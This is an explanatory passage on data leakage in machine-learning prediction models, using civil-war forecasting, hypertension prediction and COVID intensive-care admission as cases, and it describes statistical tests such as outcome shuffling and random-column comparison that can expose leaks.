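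The preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), traces how the forest's error arose. Over 95% of the values in the test data were missing. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps in the training and test data together, with software that also used the outcomes, including those the forest was supposed to predict. For agricultural exports as a share of the economy, the filled-in values for peaceful years clustered in a narrow range, apart from those for years in which a war began. Trees can isolate such a range with two splits, whereas logistic regression has only one coefficient per predictor and cannot. (The corrected 0.64 is itself a rough figure, since most of the test data still consist of filled-in values.)

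According to the preprint, agricultural exports had the highest gain importance in this forest. *Improving the performance and explainability of civil war onset predictive models*, which discusses the same forest, puts national poverty first and says this reinforces nearly every study of the causes of civil war from the preceding decade. The two accounts conflict, but either ranking would look reasonable to a political scientist, because the predictors were all plausible and the leak was in their values.

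A simulation in the preprint isolates the effect using a single predictor, whose average differs by one standard deviation between war and peace. With complete data, no rule could classify more than about 69% of cases correctly. Kapoor and Narayanan deleted up to 95% of the values and filled the gaps as before. The forest's measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values.

### When a ranking does expose a leak

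A predictor with far more importance than anyone can explain deserves more weight than a general sense that the ranking looks right or wrong. If 2% of sound models and 30% of unsound ones had such a predictor, finding one would lower a forecaster's confidence that the model is sound from 0.50 to 0.06.

In *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018) trained XGBoost to predict high blood pressure from the health records of 823,627 people in Maine who had not been diagnosed with it, then tested the model on the following year's records. Its AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier models, and it was already in use in the state. The paper's summary highlights diabetes, heart disease, mental illness and social conditions, all plausible predictors.

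The full ranking was in an appendix. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, pointed out that five of its top six predictors were common drugs for high blood pressure. Many of the patients taking them probably already had hypertension but no diagnosis on record. The model could then score well by identifying these patients instead of predicting new cases. Some of these drugs also treat heart failure, so a prescription doesn't always mean that the patient has hypertension. Nobody has published the model's AUC without these drugs as predictors, and the corresponding author did not respond when the journal invited a reply.

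The forward test had not exposed the problem, because the next year's records had the same gaps. The problem was visible in the ranking, partly because the software could choose from over 15,000 candidate predictors, but someone still had to recognise the drugs and ask why a patient without hypertension would be taking them.

### Throwing out a good model

Readers can also make the opposite error and discard a good model because one of its predictors looks odd. With the first set of illustrative rates, one in four models with an implausible ranking is sound. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, one participant who saw the real SHAP charts objected to marital status as the top predictor of income and asked whether lenders should favour married people. That is a fair objection to using the model for loans, but not evidence that its predictions are inaccurate. A predictor can be useful without being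 a cause, as with the warning light in the previous section.

In *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* (2026), contact with the health system was among the leading predictors, along with age and body mass index. Seeing a doctor does not cause high blood pressure, but the study counted men as having hypertension when they received drugs for it, and a man who never sees a doctor is unlikely to get a prescription. The predictor therefore makes sense for forecasting prescriptions, but it would be more worrying in a forecast of blood pressure itself, because the model could underestimate the risk for men who avoid doctors.

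### Tests that unsound models fail

A forecaster can learn more from tests whose results differ sharply between sound and unsound models. The four tests below are suited to different faults.

| Test | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on shuffled outcomes | Importance due to chance; test outcomes that reached the training data | Predictors that result from the outcome |
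| Add random predictors | Predictors that do no better than noise | Leakage |
| Remove a predictor and rescore | How much of the accuracy depends on it | Leakage spread over many predictors |
| Check when each value became available | Information from after the forecast date | Noise, and links that have since disappeared |

**Shuffled outcomes.** Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, proposed a test that, despite the title, shuffles the outcome instead of a predictor. They wanted to correct the bias of random forests towards predictors with many categories. The analyst shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model, records every predictor's importance and repeats this K times. The p-value of a predictor is

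p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + K)

A predictor with many possible thresholds also gets high scores on shuffled outcomes, so comparing its real score with those scores removes its advantage. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

The two-tree example is small enough to work through every possible shuffle:

| Predictor | Real gain | Average gain on shuffled outcomes | Shuffles that match or beat the real gain |
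|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 11.6 | 10% |
| B | 3 | 11.6 | 53% |

B's gain is clearly unremarkable. A's gain is the highest possible, but with six observations, one shuffle in ten separates low and high outcomes just as cleanly, so there are too few observations to rule out chance.

The comparison is too strict for weak predictors, because shuffling also destroys the signal from A and leaves far more variation for B to fit. In the real model, B can fit only the variation that A leaves, and a random predictor of the same kind would have had a gain of 3 in just 13% of cases.

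The analyst can also test the whole procedure by scoring the forecasts of the models retrained on shuffled outcomes. The AUC should be about 0.5, because there is nothing real to predict. A clearly higher value means that information about the test outcomes has reached the model. The analyst has to shuffle the outcomes before any other step. If Muchlinski and colleagues had done so, their software would have used the shuffled outcomes to fill in the missing values, and the forest should have seemed to predict those outcomes too. Shuffling after filling in the missing values would not have revealed the error. The test would also not detect the problem with the blood-pressure drugs, because shuffling breaks the link between prescriptions and diagnoses.

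Shuffling monthly inflation one month at a time removes the persistence that lets two unrelated series appear to move together, so chance links look more significant than they are. The analyst can instead shift the whole outcome series by a random number of months, moving the months that run past the end to the beginning. Neighbouring shifts are nearly identical, so 240 months still give only a rough p-value.

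A quicker check is to add columns of random numbers and see which real predictors rank above them. One column is not enough. If a useless predictor is interchangeable with the random columns, it has a 50% chance of outranking one column and a 1/(k + 1) chance of outranking all k, which is 5% for 19 columns. The chance of a false result rises with the number of useless predictors. With 12 of them and 19 random columns, the chance that at least one outranks all the random columns is 12/31, or 39%. Lowering it to 5% would take 228 random columns.

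The random columns also need to resemble the real predictors. A predictor with hundreds of values too easily outranks a random yes-or-no column, and a series with a trend too easily outranks independent random numbers. Copies of the real predictors, shifted in time by different amounts, avoid both problems. Since extra columns can make the forecasts worse, the analyst should remove them after the test.

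Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues demonstrated the test of removing a suspect predictor on a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would be admitted to intensive care. The model used mechanical ventilation as a predictor, although patients usually go on a ventilator only after admission. Without it, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of predicted admissions that were correct fell from 49% to 17%. These drops show how much of the accuracy came from ventilation. They do not prove leakage, because removing a strong, legitimate predictor would have the same effect, so identifying ventilation as a leak requires knowledge of how hospitals work.

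Suspect predictors that overlap, such as the five blood-pressure drugs, have to be removed together. In the civil-war data, the filled-in values of many predictors revealed the outcome, so removing only agricultural exports would have made little difference.

The test data also need enough events. Kapoor and Narayanan recalculated the uncertainty for another civil-war model, whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Its AUC was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. With so few events, a fall as large as the one for ventilation could easily be due to chance.

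The same test can justify keeping an odd-looking predictor if walk-forward forecasts get clearly worse without it and its values were available in time for each forecast.

**Dates of availability.** For economic series, Agyekum and Obese give a precise rule for reconstructing what a forecaster knew. For each forecast date, the analyst takes the latest version of every figure published on or before that date and leaves blank any figure not yet published, even if it describes an earlier month. The rule matters because nearly all the monthly figures for US payroll jobs in their data changed after first publication.

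The analyst should apply the same cut-off to everything calculated from the data, including the values that fill gaps and the choice of predictors. The civil-war forest fails this check because its filled-in values depended on outcomes that no forecaster could have known.

Kapoor and Narayanan turn such checks into a form with 21 questions, called a model info sheet, in which researchers must justify their predictors and explain how they kept test data out of training. They tried it on the four flawed civil-war papers and found that filling it in would have revealed every leak they had identified. They acknowledge that researchers can fill it in wrongly, and that outsiders cannot check the answers without the code and data.

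Shuffling the outcomes can expose leaks like the one in the civil-war data, so Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues go too far in arguing that no statistical method can detect leakage. But their claim fits the hypertension model. Even the dates look correct there, because the prescriptions came before the recorded diagnoses. The diagnosis dates are misleading, though, because many patients probably had hypertension before anyone recorded it. Ye and colleagues excluded people with an earlier diagnosis. Also excluding people already taking blood-pressure drugs would have made the test much closer to predicting new disease.
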